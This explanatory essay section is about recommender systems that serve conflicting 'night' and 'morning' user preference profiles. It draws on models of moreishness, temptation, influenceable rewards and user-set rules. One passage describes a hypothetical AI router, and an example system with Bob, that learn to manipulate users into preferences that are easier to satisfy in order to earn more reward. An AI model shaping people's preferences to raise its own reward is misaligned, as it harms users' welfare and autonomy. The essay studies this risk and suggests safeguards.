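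### How engagement can rise while welfare falls

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, assume that the reflective preferences are the user's actual ones. They ask what happens when a platform sincerely wants to make users happy but observes only their behaviour. In their model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share one user, who watches a series of items. Four quantities describe the situation:

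- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self wants more.
- W is the value of what the user could have done instead of watching one item.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item makes the impulsive self go straight on to the next, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

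A session then has two phases. While the reflective self wants more, the user watches 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W. The expected session length T and the expected welfare S are

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

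The reflective self foresees all this, and does not open the app if S would be negative.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so the user wants to watch five items. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish.

| Moreishness p | Unwanted items | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
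| 0.833 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | User stays away | 0 | 0 |

The platform measures only session length, so a doubling looks like success until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when content varies only in moreishness, the content that produces the longest sessions gives the user no net benefit.

A platform can't tell from session length what has gone wrong, because better content also makes sessions longer. If p stays at 0 and q rises to 0.875, sessions again last eight items, but welfare is 8 instead of 2. A platform also shouldn't always minimise moreishness, because content that is hard to put down may be more valuable. If v were 2 + p in this example, welfare would peak at about 6.5 when p is 0.55.

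The same reasoning applies to break reminders. Suppose one item in ten is a break that has no value or pull and leaves the reflective self's interest unchanged. With p at 0.8, the breaks shorten sessions from 9 items to 8.1 and raise welfare from 1 to 1.9, but with p at 0 they lower welfare from 5 to 4.4. To find out which case applies, a platform could ask users how long they had wanted to stay and compare the answers with how long they stayed.

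A system that learns profiles from behaviour is especially likely to make this mistake. One bad night produces nine recorded views, but the morning may produce only one remark. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioural data over-represent fast, emotional reactions, so algorithms learn patterns that are more reactive than reflective. In a mixture of profiles, the night profile could get a large share just because the user generates more data at night.

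### Good recommendations that nobody follows

A system that favours the reflective profile shouldn't simply recommend whatever that profile ranks highest. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) describe in *Recommendation and Temptation* how one of them ordered a DVD of the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* and returned it unwatched four months later. In their model, each option has an enrichment value, which is what the user really wants to maximise, and a temptation value. The user chooses the option with the highest weighted sum of the two, with weights of, for example, 0.4 for enrichment and 0.6 for temptation.

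| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 5 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Comedy episode | 3 | 4 | 3.6 |
| A rival video app | 0 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Sleep | 6 | 1 | 3.0 |

If the user would otherwise open the rival app, recommending the documentary achieves nothing because they will still open it, while recommending the comedy raises enrichment from 0 to 3. But if the user would otherwise go to sleep, the comedy lowers enrichment from 6 to 3, so the system should recommend only items that won't tempt the user, or make no recommendation.

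The system therefore has to predict the user's choice with one set of weights and evaluate the result with another. In tests on simulated users and real film ratings, Anwar and colleagues' method did better than systems that used only past choices or only enrichment. The method relies on the assumption that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it.

### A router that can change the active profile

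In all these examples, the profiles exist independently of the system. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems whose actions can change the preferences people use to judge those systems. It extends the standard model of sequential decisions so that each action affects both the state of the world and the person's "cognitive state", which determines how the person scores the next action.

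In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He initially hates them and scores being shown them at −100, but they turn him into a conspiracy theorist who scores being shown more at +100. If the system maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step, its best policy over any period longer than two steps is to convert him.

A router that chooses between profiles could have the same incentive. Suppose it earns 0.6 points for each item it recommends while the user is in a reflective mood. If it instead opens with a clip that earns only 0.2 but starts the user scrolling, each later item earns 0.9. Over an evening of H items, the totals are 0.6H and 0.2 + 0.9(H − 1), so starting the user scrolling earns more if the evening has at least three items. Over 20 items, it earns 17.3 points instead of 12. If the morning profile gives the opening clip 0.2 and each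 later item only 0.1, the same 20 items are worth 2.1 points by that standard.

The router can learn to manipulate people even if nobody designed it to, if training rewards it for approval at each moment and the night profile is easier to satisfy. Developers could remove the direct incentive by training the router to identify the situation, with no reward for approval, and by keeping its choice of profile separate from what it recommends.

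Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should judge a system. The table applies them to the scroller.

| Preferences that count | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Those active at each moment | The system gains by starting the user scrolling |
| Those the user ends up with | The system gains by making the user stop minding |
| Those the user started with | A rule continues after the user has changed their mind |
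| Those the user would have had without the system | The system gets no credit for helping the user form better habits |
| Those active at each moment, with any influence forbidden | Doing nothing may be the only permitted action |
| Those active now, counting only the next step | Clickbait can still pay off |
| One profile chosen in advance | The scrolling stops if that is the morning profile, but somebody has to justify the choice |
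| All profiles the user could come to have | The system does nothing when night and morning disagree |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of these objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious. Their examples are deliberately simple, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would in practice.

Some evidence from a real platform suggests that influence can be accidental. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a temporary campaign to promote social good. The recommendation algorithm learned from users' responses to the campaign, and the platform became more engaging even after the campaign ended. A break reminder could backfire in a similar way if an algorithm learned which videos bring people back after a break.

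### Paternalism and the override

The main objection to favouring the morning profile is that it is paternalistic. A developer who treats it as the real user overrules an adult's decision about how to spend an evening. The morning view may also be less authentic. For someone with two jobs, the evening may be the only free time, and their morning resolution to stop may come from articles about screen time rather than real regret.

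A developer can still try to favour the preferences a user holds on reflection without imposing them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, accepts reliance on the assistant that the person "would endorse on reflection". It also says the model should respect users' decisions about their own lives and avoid paternalism. The document leaves the balance to the model's judgment, which suits unusual cases but makes it harder for users to predict how the model will respond when their profiles conflict.

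Reflective endorsement may not be enough if the system has helped to produce it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that interaction with AI partly constructs people's preferences, and that developers should govern how those preferences change over time. Their conditions for such changes include endorsement on reflection, a sound basis in knowledge, and limits on manipulation.

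#### Rules that users set themselves

The strongest reply to the charge of paternalism is to let users set the rule, such as "no videos after midnight on weekdays". The choice is still made away from the temptation, but the user makes it, and the rule covers only what they asked for. It remains unclear how firmly the rule should bind them. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The rule is useless if the assistant always gives in, but Alice cannot change her mind if it never does.

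Letting the user override the rule with a little effort is a compromise. If that effort is equivalent to losing 1 point, the user will stop on nights when carrying on is worth less than that, and continue when it is worth more, such as when a friend is broadcasting live. However, an intense craving can justify the effort as easily as a good reason can. Letting the user name exceptions earlier in the day would help to separate good reasons from cravings.

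An override also gives the system information. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models users who decide rationally whether to engage with something but impulsively how long to continue. If someone spends 30 minutes on a tempting feed and 10 on a calmer one, an algorithm that maximises viewing time will favour the tempting feed unless the user refuses it more than two thirds of the time. With each refusal, the user misses whatever they would have enjoyed, so only users who plan far enough ahead will find this worthwhile. Shirali shows mathematically that a signal that takes a little extra effort, such as an additional click to express disinterest, can greatly reduce how far ahead users need to plan.

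Users also need to see their profiles so that they can delete, for example, a night profile that the system inferred from a week of insomnia. A record of how often the system served each profile would help show whether the router was drifting towards the one that is easiest to satisfy.

Sometimes a system can avoid choosing between the profiles by suggesting a plan for the whole week. Suppose the user scrolls on Tuesday and Wednesday nights, and each night scores +2 on the night profile and −4 on the morning profile. Scrolling on Friday instead would score +5 and −1, raising the weekly night total from 4 to 5 and the morning total from −8 to −1. The profiles still conflict over whether to scroll on any single night, but the new plan scores higher on both, so even the most cautious rule would allow the system to suggest it.
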